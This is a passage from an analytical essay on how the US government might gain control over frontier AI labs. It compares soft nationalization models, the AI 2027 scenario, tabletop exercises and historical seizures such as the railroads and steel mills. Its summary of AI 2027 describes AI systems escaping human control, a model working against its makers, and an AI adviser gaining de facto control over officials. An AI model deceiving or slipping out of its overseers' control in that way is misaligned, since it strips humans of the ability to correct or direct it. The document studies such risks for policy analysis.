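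The other end of the table has a similar problem. If a full buyout is one of the levers of soft nationalization, then the claim that soft nationalization will nearly always be enough is true almost by definition. A fair test would exclude both ends. The model would be right if officials gained a veto over some of the labs' important decisions, or began to direct part of their work, while the labs stayed privately owned and kept competing. It would be wrong if the labs still made all their own decisions after several serious security scares, or if the government went straight to a takeover.

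Cheng and Katzke's rule is that officials will, in any situation, pick a package that gives them enough control to protect national security and is legally, politically and practically feasible. It is hard to derive a particular package from this rule without knowing in advance how much control is enough, or what courts and voters will tolerate. They planned to fill this gap the following quarter with a fuller report on each lever's legal basis, side effects and likelihood of use. That report does not seem to have appeared, so the short scenarios in the original are the best guide to how they connect triggers with levers.

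### Three scenarios

Cheng and Katzke present the scenarios as illustrations and do not claim that any of them is likely.

The scenario with the least government control takes place in early 2027. China and Saudi Arabia offer top AI researchers tens of millions of dollars a year, paid upfront. American labs can't compete because most of their pay comes as shares that are hard to sell, and hundreds of researchers leave. The US government requires key researchers to work for organizations based in the United States and bars them from traveling to certain countries. It places permanent liaisons in the labs to identify these people. It also expands joint research programs that pay researchers millions upfront and move some of these researchers from commercial products to government priorities.

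These levers fit the trigger because better computer security would not stop researchers from leaving with what they know. Officials can only pay people to stay or prevent them from leaving, and either way they need someone inside the lab to tell them which researchers matter. The labs would probably cooperate, since they are losing staff.

The restrictions on movement are harder to explain if officials prefer the least intrusive measure that works, because they could match the foreign offers instead. Cheng and Katzke don't say why they wouldn't, but cost is a plausible reason. Paying 300 researchers $30 million each would cost $9 billion a year, and Congress might balk at giving that much to people who are already well paid. The joint programs in the scenario offer only millions, so many researchers would still have a reason to leave. Cheng and Katzke rate government control here as low,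 which is fair for the labs, since they still decide what to train and release, but much less so for engineers who may no longer take jobs abroad.

The medium-control scenario begins in late 2029, when American intelligence finds that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones that can fight without human intervention. The drones might get through American and Taiwanese air defenses. The news leaks and alarms the public. China has moved ahead because it tied its AI labs closely to its defense industry, while Washington mostly funded exploratory research.

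The government responds with five measures. It requires labs to devote substantial resources to a military AI partnership, and it requires key staff to hold security clearances. It restricts the sharing of research with non-allied countries, and it starts issuing permits for advanced chips because existing export controls haven't stopped smuggling. Finally, it puts its own representatives on the labs' boards.

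The partnership directly addresses the shortage of military AI, and the clearances follow from it, since people can't do classified work without them. The limits on research and chips are meant to slow China down. Board seats have the weakest connection to the trigger. If a contract already specifies what a lab must build, a government director adds little unless the lab is stalling, and no lab stalls in the scenario. It is also unclear why officials would turn first to general-purpose AI labs for drone software rather than to drone manufacturers.

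The scenario's starting point now looks out of date. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, and cites no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. If that is right, the United States moved first, three years before the scenario begins. A Chinese weapons breakthrough could still cause alarm, but some American labs would already be working with the military.

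In the high-control scenario, set in 2035, a biotech startup develops an AI technique for modeling viruses in order to make vaccines. The technique also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses that target an ethnic group or even one person, and more than 100 labs around the world could produce them. The government buys the startup at its current valuation. It becomes the staff's employer, restricts their movements, and moves them into a national AI agency. It also claims the intellectual property, bans private research on the technique, and requires licenses for related work.

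In this scenario, the dangerous knowledge fits in a document, and a company could leak it while complying with every reporting rule. That is a good reason to control the people and the files directly. But buying one company doesn't restrict the 100 other labs, so the ban and the licenses would have to provide most of the protection. The government's aims also seem to conflict, because it considers further research on the technique too dangerous to permit but moves the researchers into an agency that exists to do secure research.

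This scenario is also poor evidence about frontier labs. A startup is cheap enough for the government to buy, so the financial obstacles that Cheng and Katzke emphasize hardly apply. The government also takes full ownership without trying milder measures first. The scenario suggests that total nationalization is most likely where a company is small, its technology is narrow and a leak would be irreversible. OpenAI and Google don't fit that description, although a single dangerous project inside one of them might.

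### Would alarm overcome the obstacles?

The main objection came from a commenter named Akash. He didn't necessarily disagree that total nationalization was unlikely, but he thought Cheng and Katzke had treated AI as a normal technology. In his view, the outcome depends mostly on how worried the government becomes about superintelligence and losing control of it, and on whether officials believe it would define the future of civilization. If they became worried enough, he thought, they would find ways around the legal and economic problems and end up with full nationalization or something that looked the same in practice.

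Cheng replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It could tightly control AI for cyber operations and weapons, and keep the technology from China, while owning little or nothing of the labs and leaving civilian products mostly alone. It is unclear what ownership would then add to justify the trouble. This is a good answer to the claim that Washington would need to own the labs. It is less effective against Akash's other possibility, because a government that made every important decision at a privately owned lab would still be running it, which counts as takeover on the scale of stages.

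Cheng also thought that policymakers, who focus on immediate threats, might need three to five years to become as concerned about superintelligence as AI safety researchers are. Even if total nationalization is the eventual outcome, he expected officials to try some of the milder levers in the meantime. In another reply to comments, the authors estimated that government involvement would grow over two to five years and said that the success or failure of these levers would probably determine whether officials went further. They thought a jump from normal regulation to total nationalization within a couple of months was possible but unlikely.

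On this view, the two 2024 models could each be right about a different period. If officials' concern began to grow in 2024, three to five years would end between 2027 and 2029, overlapping with the years when Aschenbrenner expects the national project to start. Soft nationalization would then come first. The models still differ on whether the gradual measures would satisfy the government once it fully believed in superintelligence, which remains untested.

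The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Officials learned about Mythos in the spring and blocked Fable 5 in June, much faster than a gradual rise in concern over several years would suggest. But they used only an export order, which is in the middle of the range of possible controls, and later eased it. The alarm was about AI well short of superintelligence, so these events don't show how officials would respond to a much greater alarm.

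### A version with stages and triggers

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay updates the gradual model. Cheng and Katzke listed many levers the government could use, whereas the essay predicts that Washington would move in order through visibility, conditional permission and operational integration. By the third stage, the labs would keep selected models in secure facilities and receive priority access to chips and electricity. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these stages failed to meet the government's expectations, or after a crisis.

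This order makes the model easier to test, because a takeover that skipped the earlier stages without a crisis would count against it. Officials would also plausibly prefer gradual steps because the labs are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals, chip purchases and consumer products. Seizing one would raise questions about compensation, liability, antitrust and the Constitution that nobody could resolve quickly. Officials could avoid most of these questions by treating the labs like defense contractors, which remain private but depend on the government, employ people with clearances and give the government priority in an emergency. According to the essay, this is the more likely result unless a sudden leap in AI's abilities changes the politics.

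The essay's four triggers could push Washington into operational integration or further. One is a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, which would have the strongest effect if the lab itself said general release was unsafe. A company that withholds a product as too dangerous for the public has accepted the main premise behind state control, and officials can ask why the company should be the one to decide. Mythos was an early case. This kind of trigger would probably lead to control over releases, since the danger comes from who can use the model.

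Loss of visibility would instead lead officials to want compulsory reports and inspectors. If they learned too late about a large training run or a jump in capability, or couldn't evaluate it independently, a veto over releases would not be enough, because they wouldn't know when to use it. Washington could therefore return to the visibility stage and strengthen it, even after starting to block models.

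If the military came to depend on a lab's models, officials would demand guaranteed access and the right to override the lab's limits on use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who could set such limits. A lab's refusal matters far more once cyber operations or targeting depend on its model, so the government is likely to respond more forcefully as its reliance on the lab grows.

The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has combined frontier models with its military systems. The discovery that China was training models at scale in foreign data centers might have a similar effect. Officials would then have to choose between restricting the rival through export controls and chip permits and speeding up US development through government-directed computing power. The essay doesn't say which they would choose, though the choice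 would greatly affect the labs.

The essay adds two feedback effects that Cheng and Katzke did not work out. China already has many ways to steer private companies, including licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to seize them. Even so, each country may read the other's gradual measures as preparation for war. American analysts often see Chinese labs as effectively nationalized, and Chinese analysts see engineers from Anthropic at the NSA. If both governments respond by tightening control over their labs, that control could keep growing without any new trigger.

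The other effect works against control. When Washington can delay or restrict an American model through a secret process, foreign governments and businesses have more reason to use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. They might accept a weaker model in exchange for reliable access. Officials who want American AI to dominate the world market therefore set back that goal each time they intervene. Without measurements of either effect, it is hard to say which is stronger.

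The essay also predicts that cloud companies will become informal regulators, because they host the models and can see how customers use them. According to press reports it cites, Amazon Web Services alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5. Control could then depend on a company that competes with the lab or invests in it, a complication missing from the 2024 list.

The essay predicts that the dispute over Fable 5 will probably strengthen the case for a formal review process with clearer authority, because the officials involved had improvised. This looks half right so far, since pressure on the labs increased over the following months but the framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in mid-October. Government control can evidently grow for some time without becoming formal, which makes it harder to observe.

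### Utilities, emergencies and public stakes

In spring 2026, The Atlantic published *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, a survey of the government's options by Matteo Wong and Lila Shroff. According to a summary by Claw Times, they drew on about a dozen conversations with legal scholars, AI policy experts and former Pentagon and Trump administration officials. They agree with Cheng and Katzke about total nationalization. Top researchers would work in secure government rooms and the military would control the computing power, but this is "in all likelihood not going to happen". The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the industry is worth trillions of dollars.

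The survey's most useful addition is utility regulation. The government could regulate AI like electricity by capping prices at cost plus a margin, setting reliability standards and guaranteeing every customer a basic level of access. Cheng and Katzke's nearest equivalent is a cap on investors' returns. Utility rules could give officials much power over a lab's business, but they would conflict with security controls because a utility has to serve everyone and officials worried about cyberattacks want to decide who gets the most capable models. A government that tried both would probably have to separate ordinary models from dangerous ones.

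Claw Times describes soft nationalization as "current policy" and gives several examples besides the Intel stake. Paul Nakasone, a retired director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. A new Army technology unit recruited its first four members from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to send engineers to work alongside the military. These ties give officials contacts and information, but no veto over a lab's decisions. In 2024, a commenter on Cheng and Katzke's model wondered whether Washington might control a lab through quiet, informal pressure, and whether it had played a part in Nakasone's appointment. Nobody in that discussion offered evidence that it had. If such pressure exists, a model that relies on published orders and contracts will underestimate government control.

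The survey also considers emergency powers, including the Defense Production Act. A single anonymous source with knowledge of the discussions told The Atlantic that talk of using the act had increased inside the administration after Anthropic announced Mythos, but officials often discuss powers they never use. Several senators have proposed bills that would direct federal agencies to study "potential nationalization". The Cairo Review describes similar language in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn as a sign of contingency planning. That seems right, since a study gives the government no new power over a lab.

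An economic emergency could also lead to government control. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told The Atlantic that nationalization could become "potentially imperative" if AI replaced much of the workforce and a handful of companies ran most of the economy, according to Claw Times. Cheng and Katzke also mention economic stability and note that the government has taken over huge companies in past crises, but they consider economic stability less relevant to their levers. Mass unemployment would create pressure to share the profits, which security measures such as clearances and export orders don't do.

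The labs might welcome a government stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government 5% of the company, presented as a way for citizens to benefit from AI. He argues that companies facing public distrust could gain legitimacy from a small public stake without voting rights. He also concludes that nationalization has already begun, but he counts equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts as its beginning, a definition broad enough to include many farms and airlines.

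Some executives take the possibility of a takeover seriously. In March, Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had warned that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalization if it expected to eliminate white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so Karp has an interest in persuading other firms to cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better for the government to build AGI, but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Executives who fear a takeover may accept milder demands, and the government could then gain influence over a lab without issuing an order.

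## AI 2027 and tabletop exercises

The soft nationalization model predicts that officials will keep adding measures, but it doesn't specify who acts first or how the lab responds. A writer has to settle both questions when working through a scenario month by month. In a tabletop exercise, organizers assign roles and the players decide.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known written scenario, *AI 2027*. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Most of the story is about AI systems that escape human control. The government has a smaller part, which centers on an invented lab, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. OpenBrain builds a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5 and races an invented Chinese company,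 DeepCent.

### The government's moves

| Date | What happens | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | No single event; the models keep improving | The Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain decides Agent-2 is too dangerous to release | About 50 officials know what the model can do |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain presents Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human hackers | Officials discuss nationalization, but the president only adds security rules to the contract |
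| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights | Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
| May 2027 | Officials see an early Agent-3 and worry that staff will leak research secrets | The contract makes OpenBrain's model staff get security clearances within two months |
| August 2027 | AI systems visibly take over AI research | The White House wiretaps employees, tightens chip exports and plans to use the Defense Production Act against trailing labs |
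| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that Agent-4 may be working against its makers | A joint Oversight Committee of officials and executives starts to manage OpenBrain |

The government controls OpenBrain mostly through the Pentagon contract. Officials use it to impose security rules and clearances, then amend it to create the committee, all without a new law. Congress sends subpoenas after the leak but does little else to the lab. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. That assumption will soon be tested, since the Democrats take over both chambers a month before the story's first crisis.

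OpenBrain lets the officials in willingly. Its leaders think that only the executive branch can stop them and that it might find out about Agent-2 anyway. The White House can also cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that companies would also want help protecting their weights. Cheng and Katzke's argument depends on a lab's interests diverging from the government's, but in this scenario the government gets its first foothold because their interests align.

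The nationalization debate in *AI 2027* is short. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. The president defers to advisers from the tech industry, who warn that a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". When the theft occurs later, the president does not reconsider this decision, but responds by putting guards inside the lab and ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought the discovery of Chinese spies could help trigger the final decision to start a national project.

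Because of the clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans and people with suspect political views. It does the same to people who sympathize with AI safety, because managers fear they will become whistleblowers. One spy remains undetected until officials wiretap the staff in August. Some of the security measures also apply at the trailing labs.

In August the White House also draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act if America's lead comes under threat. Officials would take the trailing American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 predicts "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resist, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether the act permits anything similar.

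The Oversight Committee is created because the AI may be misaligned, one private company may be gaining too much power, and the public is angry about jobs. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts but gives up after intense protests by employees. The employees protect the company's management when its lawyers and shareholders don't. Cheng and Katzke's list of legal and financial barriers doesn't include this kind of employee opposition.

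AI 2027 moves from the visibility stage almost directly to operational integration, and conditional permission hardly appears. In July 2027 of the scenario, outside evaluators find that a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, would be extremely dangerous if terrorists got hold of its weights. OpenBrain releases the model a week after giving it to the evaluators, and nobody in the government stops the release. The real government blocked Fable 5 in June 2026, before it had put any guards or managers in charge of a lab. In AI 2027, the most dangerous models stay inside the company, so officials try to secure the building. The real officials in 2026 were worried about products that customers could already use, and an export order was a quicker way to restrict those.

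### Two endings

The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 for its own research. It votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other.

If it continues, the government gains little formal power over the lab. DeepCent falls further behind, so the condition for using the Defense Production Act never arises. The president turns down a Chinese offer of a pause. Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to officials and executives, and by 2028 they almost always accept its recommendations. The government keeps its committee seats and its right to approve major decisions, but no longer controls anything in practice. The stages of control do not cover this possibility, because they all rest on the assumption that whoever runs the lab can control the system.

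If the committee votes to slow down, government control increases sharply. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a safer but weaker model, so it loses most of its lead. The president tries to make up the difference by using the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading competitors, and OpenBrain buys most of their computing power. The rival chief executives accept token payments and don't sue because they get a place in the merged project.

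The new committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All members must approve changes to the document that sets the model's goals and rules, and each can read the logs of how the others use the model. The committee also decides how much the AI may help candidates in the 2028 election, and gives both major parties equal access. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow.

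AI 2027 calls this merger "soft nationalization", but Cheng and Katzke use the term differently. In AI 2027, the leading labs stop competing and share one management under the president, which is much closer to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted. However, Aschenbrenner's government merges the labs to win the race, whereas the government in AI 2027 does so to keep its lead after slowing down for safety. So people concerned about safety, not only hawks, might favor consolidation.

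The merger depends on the rival executives' consent. If even one sued, the case could easily outlast the few months in which the computing power matters. The slowdown ending is therefore weak evidence that a president could force such a merger, but it is useful for identifying signs to watch for, such as rival labs negotiating for places in a joint project.

### How the timeline has held up

In early 2026, the writers graded their predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares how fast each measurable quantity moved with its pace in the scenario, then averages the results by category. By this measure, progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, with a median of 84%, but the writers trust those figures less because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Most of the qualitative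 predictions were on pace.

The results varied a lot by metric. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation later than predicted. One of the graders later wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story. The speedup that AI gives to AI research was well behind the story, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of the starting speedup.

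The 65% score covers technology and business. It would be a mistake to apply it to the scenario's predictions about the government's actions, because the 2025 chapters contain almost no politics beyond a line in which OpenBrain reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests.

Slowing the scenario's timeline to 65% of its pace anyway would move the theft from 22 months after publication to about February 2028. The Oversight Committee's formation would move from 30 months after publication to about February 2029, shortly after a new president takes office. This is awkward because the story depends on a president who has followed the project from the beginning, and a new one with different advisers might choose quite differently. The writers' own adjusted estimate, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, puts the rapid takeoff later still, from mid-2028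 to mid-2030.

Actual politics has moved faster than the politics in AI 2027. In the scenario, the government has a contract and some well-informed officials before February 2027. By October 2026, the real government had blocked a model, set up early access to others and created a task force. The Pentagon also began working with the labs earlier than in the scenario, and its dispute with Anthropic was public. Slower technical progress therefore doesn't have to delay government control, because officials respond to the models they have, and AI's hacking ability alarmed them well before AI could automate research.

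The grading found that the gap between the top American labs was zero to two months, while AI 2027 had predicted three to nine. This error matters more for government control than the pace does. When one lab clearly leads, officials know where to send their security staff and which company should get everyone's chips. When several labs are nearly level, choosing one becomes a political fight, and the companies that lose have good reason to sue. A close race therefore makes the merger in the slowdown ending harder to arrange and favors measures that apply to all the labs.

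In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, the American government in the scenario realizes in the late 2020s that it has no control over events while the race continues. He explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China.

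*AI 2040* would give governments considerable control over the speed of AI development without a merger. Several companies in several countries would continue development slowly and under verification, and would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios. Cheng and Katzke predicted that Washington would slow its own labs only if an agreement also bound China, and the plan meets that condition. The plan shows what negotiated control could look like, but it isn't evidence that such control is coming, and Kokotajlo himself thinks the audience is "probably not going to listen".

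### What happens when people play the roles

Tabletop exercises are games that simulate a crisis, in which a facilitator decides what happens after each move. Three groups of these games deal with advanced AI, and they differ in who plays.

Intelligence Rising, which dates from 2018, is a game about a race among states and companies. Players represent four or more of them, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. The early versions were free-form role play, but the designers turned it into a structured game during a five-day session in Oxford in 2019 and worked on it again in 2020. By 2024 its facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years. They repeatedly saw races destabilize the simulated world, and they found that players had difficulty aligning companies' interests with those of their governments.

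Since the company has its own player, the American side can't assume that a lab will obey and has to offer or threaten something. The game therefore tests the bargaining in *AI 2027* better than an exercise in which everybody works for the president would.

The research organization RAND uses the second kind of setup in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In each two-hour session, the players form a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and must recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND's Rich Girven reported in 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions over the previous year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 people a session. The total number of games has since risen to the hundreds, according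 to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

In one of these scenarios, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players generally favored investment and a framework for engaging with companies. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal processes.

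The players worked from the same scenario but disagreed over what to do because they disagreed about the technology. This supports Akash's objection to Cheng and Katzke, that the outcome depends mostly on how seriously officials take superintelligence. It also suggests watching for senior officials who begin to say that being first by a few months would decide everything, since they are more likely to use emergency powers than officials who expect a long competition.

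Other sessions led to milder ideas. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on issues that players raised to list capabilities the government might develop, including monitoring the spread of AI, better early warning of biological threats, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. These would mainly help officials see what is happening, and none requires the government to run a lab. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers a third scenario, but it rests on four runs, too few to establish how often any outcome occurs.

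The third group of games helped to produce *AI 2027*. A typical AI Futures game lasts six hours or more, and players represent the governments, the labs and sometimes the AI systems. *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, according to *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*. The games and the story are therefore not independent evidence. If an American president in the story does what players did in the games, that part of the story may have come from the games.

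The share of games in which the American side took over a lab would be the most valuable result for a scenario model, but these exercises have not produced a rate that anyone could apply to real presidents. RAND's findings concern what players recommended and why. Even a complete count would combine games with different starting points and rules, including some in which a committee can only recommend a takeover and others in which a player can order one. The reasons players give are more informative. Some were willing to bypass normal procedure because they feared losing a decisive lead, and the same fear leads the president in *AI 2027* to prepare to seize data centers.

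### What detail adds and what it costs

Each detail added to a scenario is another thing that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose a scenario requires five events in order: a contract, a theft, security staff in the lab, clearances and a joint committee. If each has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened (an invented figure), the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%. A scenario can therefore be unlikely overall even if a reader finds every step convincing.

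Lifland told AXRP that the writers tried to make the high-level course of government involvement the most likely one, while knowing that many individual details were unlikely. The claim to test is therefore something like "the government gains a say in how the leading lab is run after a security crisis". This could come true without a theft in February or a committee in October, so it is much more probable than the full scenario.

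Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario's 2027 date for AGI is roughly their mode, the single most likely time for it to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. A reader who mistook 2027 for their median would expect the government's moves too soon.

Choosing the most likely event at every step causes the opposite problem, a scenario with too few surprises. Lifland's example is a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include one, but the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few such events. In the scenario's account of the government, they could include an unexpected court ruling, a scandal or the death of a key official, any of which might change who controls a lab.

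Still, a detailed story makes the writer explain how one step leads to the next, which a list of levers doesn't. Kokotajlo's group calls a related method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy proposal by outlining in detail how it might work in practice. To describe the merger in the slowdown ending, the writers had to explain why five companies would hand over their computers without resisting, not just say that the president uses the Defense Production Act. Their answer is that the executives get seats in the new project, a condition that observers can look for.

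The writers tried for some time to produce a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them. Their failure may reflect the limits of a small group that shares many assumptions, and *AI 2040* later described a much longer slowdown, though only as a recommendation. Still, the attempt showed them which part of a hopeful scenario was hardest to justify.

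Games reduce one weakness of a written story, because the person playing China doesn't have to do what the American team finds convenient, but games also add weaknesses. After one AI Futures game, a participant thought the Chinese side could have been much bolder and wanted to try again. Facilitators have to rule quickly on complicated plans. In one variant, the organizers made the American president more worried about AI and more competent than they expect a real one to be, and the president then led an agreement to pause AI. A takeover or treaty in such a game mostly shows what follows from the assumptions.

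Experienced policymakers make the RAND sessions more realistic, but they don't face the pressures of their jobs while playing. A real commerce secretary has to consider lawsuits, donors, Congress and the next election. She may also want to keep a rival department from getting the credit, as in this year's dispute over who should test AI models. A player in a two-hour game faces no consequences for bypassing normal procedure.

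As its name suggests, "Day After AGI" starts after AGI has arrived, so the exercise skips the years that Cheng thought officials might need to become worried. The games are therefore better evidence of what officials would consider once alarmed than of when they would become alarmed.

Short games also end too soon to show whether government control lasts. A game that stopped on the evening of the Fable 5 export order would have shown that the government could shut down a frontier model in 90 minutes, but not the negotiations that brought the model back.

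## Earlier US takeovers of industries and technologies

History can show how long government control lasts and what ends it, which a short game cannot. Scenario writers rely on precedents, though each tends to choose a convenient one. Aschenbrenner prefers the Manhattan Project, while Cheng and Katzke mention inspectors at nuclear plants and rescues of large companies. The five cases in the table range from full state ownership to a shareholding without a board seat.

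| Case | Pressure | Trigger | Legal power | Degree of control | Duration and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Wartime demand for transport | Freight jams in late 1917 | A 1916 act of Congress | Takeover without ownership | 26 months; Congress set the terms of return |
| Nuclear technology | Fear of a German bomb, later a Soviet one | A 1941 British finding that a bomb was feasible, then US entry into the war | War powers, then the 1946 Atomic Energy Act | Full state ownership | Civilian monopoly until 1954; weapons monopoly continues |
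| Steel mills | The Korean War | A strike due within hours | The president's claim of inherent power | Takeover, with the managers still in place | Eight weeks; the Supreme Court |
| Cryptography | The NSA's need to read foreign messages | Publication of a new kind of encryption in 1976 | Export and secrecy laws | Conditional permission | About 24 years; foreign competition, lawsuits and industry pressure |
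| Intel | Dependence on chips made in Taiwan | Intel's losses and Trump's demand that its chief executive resign | Grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act | Stake of about 10%, no board seat | Since August 2025; the terms of the deal |

### Railroads and steel mills

By the end of 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars were backing up at the eastern ports. The railroads had set up a joint board to coordinate traffic, but antitrust law discouraged them from pooling their trains and revenue. Federal agencies had worsened the jam by marking too many shipments as urgent. On December 28, President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads under a 1916 law that let the president seize transport systems in wartime. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran them as one network. Most managers stayed, and the owners kept their shares.

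Under terms Congress set in March 1918, the government would pay each railroad a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the previous three years, and would return it within 21 months of a peace treaty. The government handed the railroads back on March 1, 1920, after losing more than $1 billion. Unions had wanted to keep them under government control, but Congress refused. The law that returned the railroads also gave federal regulators more power over rates, mergers and new share issues, which fits Leicht's claim that officials often reverse such measures only in part.

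President Harry Truman had much weaker legal support when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike over pay, and the companies would not raise wages unless the government let them raise prices. Truman feared that a shutdown would leave troops in Korea short of weapons. On April 8, hours before the strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's mills. Sawyer told the companies' managers to keep running them. Seizures like this were more familiar then, because Franklin Roosevelt had seized dozens of plants during the Second World War, mostly over labor disputes.

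The steel companies sued and won. In *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private companies, and that his role as commander in chief did not provide it. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Lawyers still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes, so Truman's power to do so was at its weakest.

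### Could the government seize a frontier lab?

The government could still lawfully seize a lab under *Youngstown*. Wilson's takeover was lawful because Congress had authorized it the year before, and a Congress alarmed by AI could pass a similar law. A president might also be able to use an old statute such as the Selective Service Act of 1948, which allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. It is unclear whether a lab's offices would count as a plant, or whether a model would count as the kind of goods the law covers.

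A lab would have a good chance of defeating a seizure that Congress had not authorized, but it might win too late. The steel case took eight weeks to reach a final ruling, which is fast for the courts but slow compared with AI development. jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a model the government obtained by compulsion would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. Officials who wanted a model for one operation could copy its weights and finish the job before any ruling. Truman could return the steel mills intact, but it would be hard to verify that the government had deleted every copy of the weights.

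The other constitutional limit is compensation, which makes a takeover expensive but doesn't forbid it. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually set the amount at market value. The government must pay even if Congress has approved the seizure or the seizure is temporary. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that the government owed money to the owner of a coal mine it had seized in 1943 to avert a strike.

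In November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That is about twelve times the yearly cost, in today's terms, of the Manhattan Project at its peak. A court might award less in compensation for a takeover, since the figure reflects what a few investors paid for a small part of the company. Renting the lab, as Wilson rented the railroads, would be cheaper. But the 1918 formula based rent on average operating income, so it fails for a company that loses money. A court would have to estimate what someone would pay to lease a frontier lab, and there is no market in such leases.

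The government also might not be able to keep a lab's researchers after paying for a takeover. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, so they could resign the next day unless Congress drafted them. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard adds that many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave. In the essay's scenario, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. Three or four senior people quit, their teams need reorganizing, investors lower the company's valuation, and customers gradually leave. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The Cairo Review describes a similar danger for China, where a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

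This scenario is plausible for a lab that resists, but it is hypothetical. By contrast, many physicists joined the Manhattan Project willingly because they feared a German bomb. AI researchers who were equally afraid of a foreign rival might stay too.

Model weights are easier to treat as property because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets. But the government could copy the weights and leave the lab its own copy. A court would then have to put a dollar value on the lost secrecy, an amount that might be small if officials used the model only for defense and kept it from competitors.

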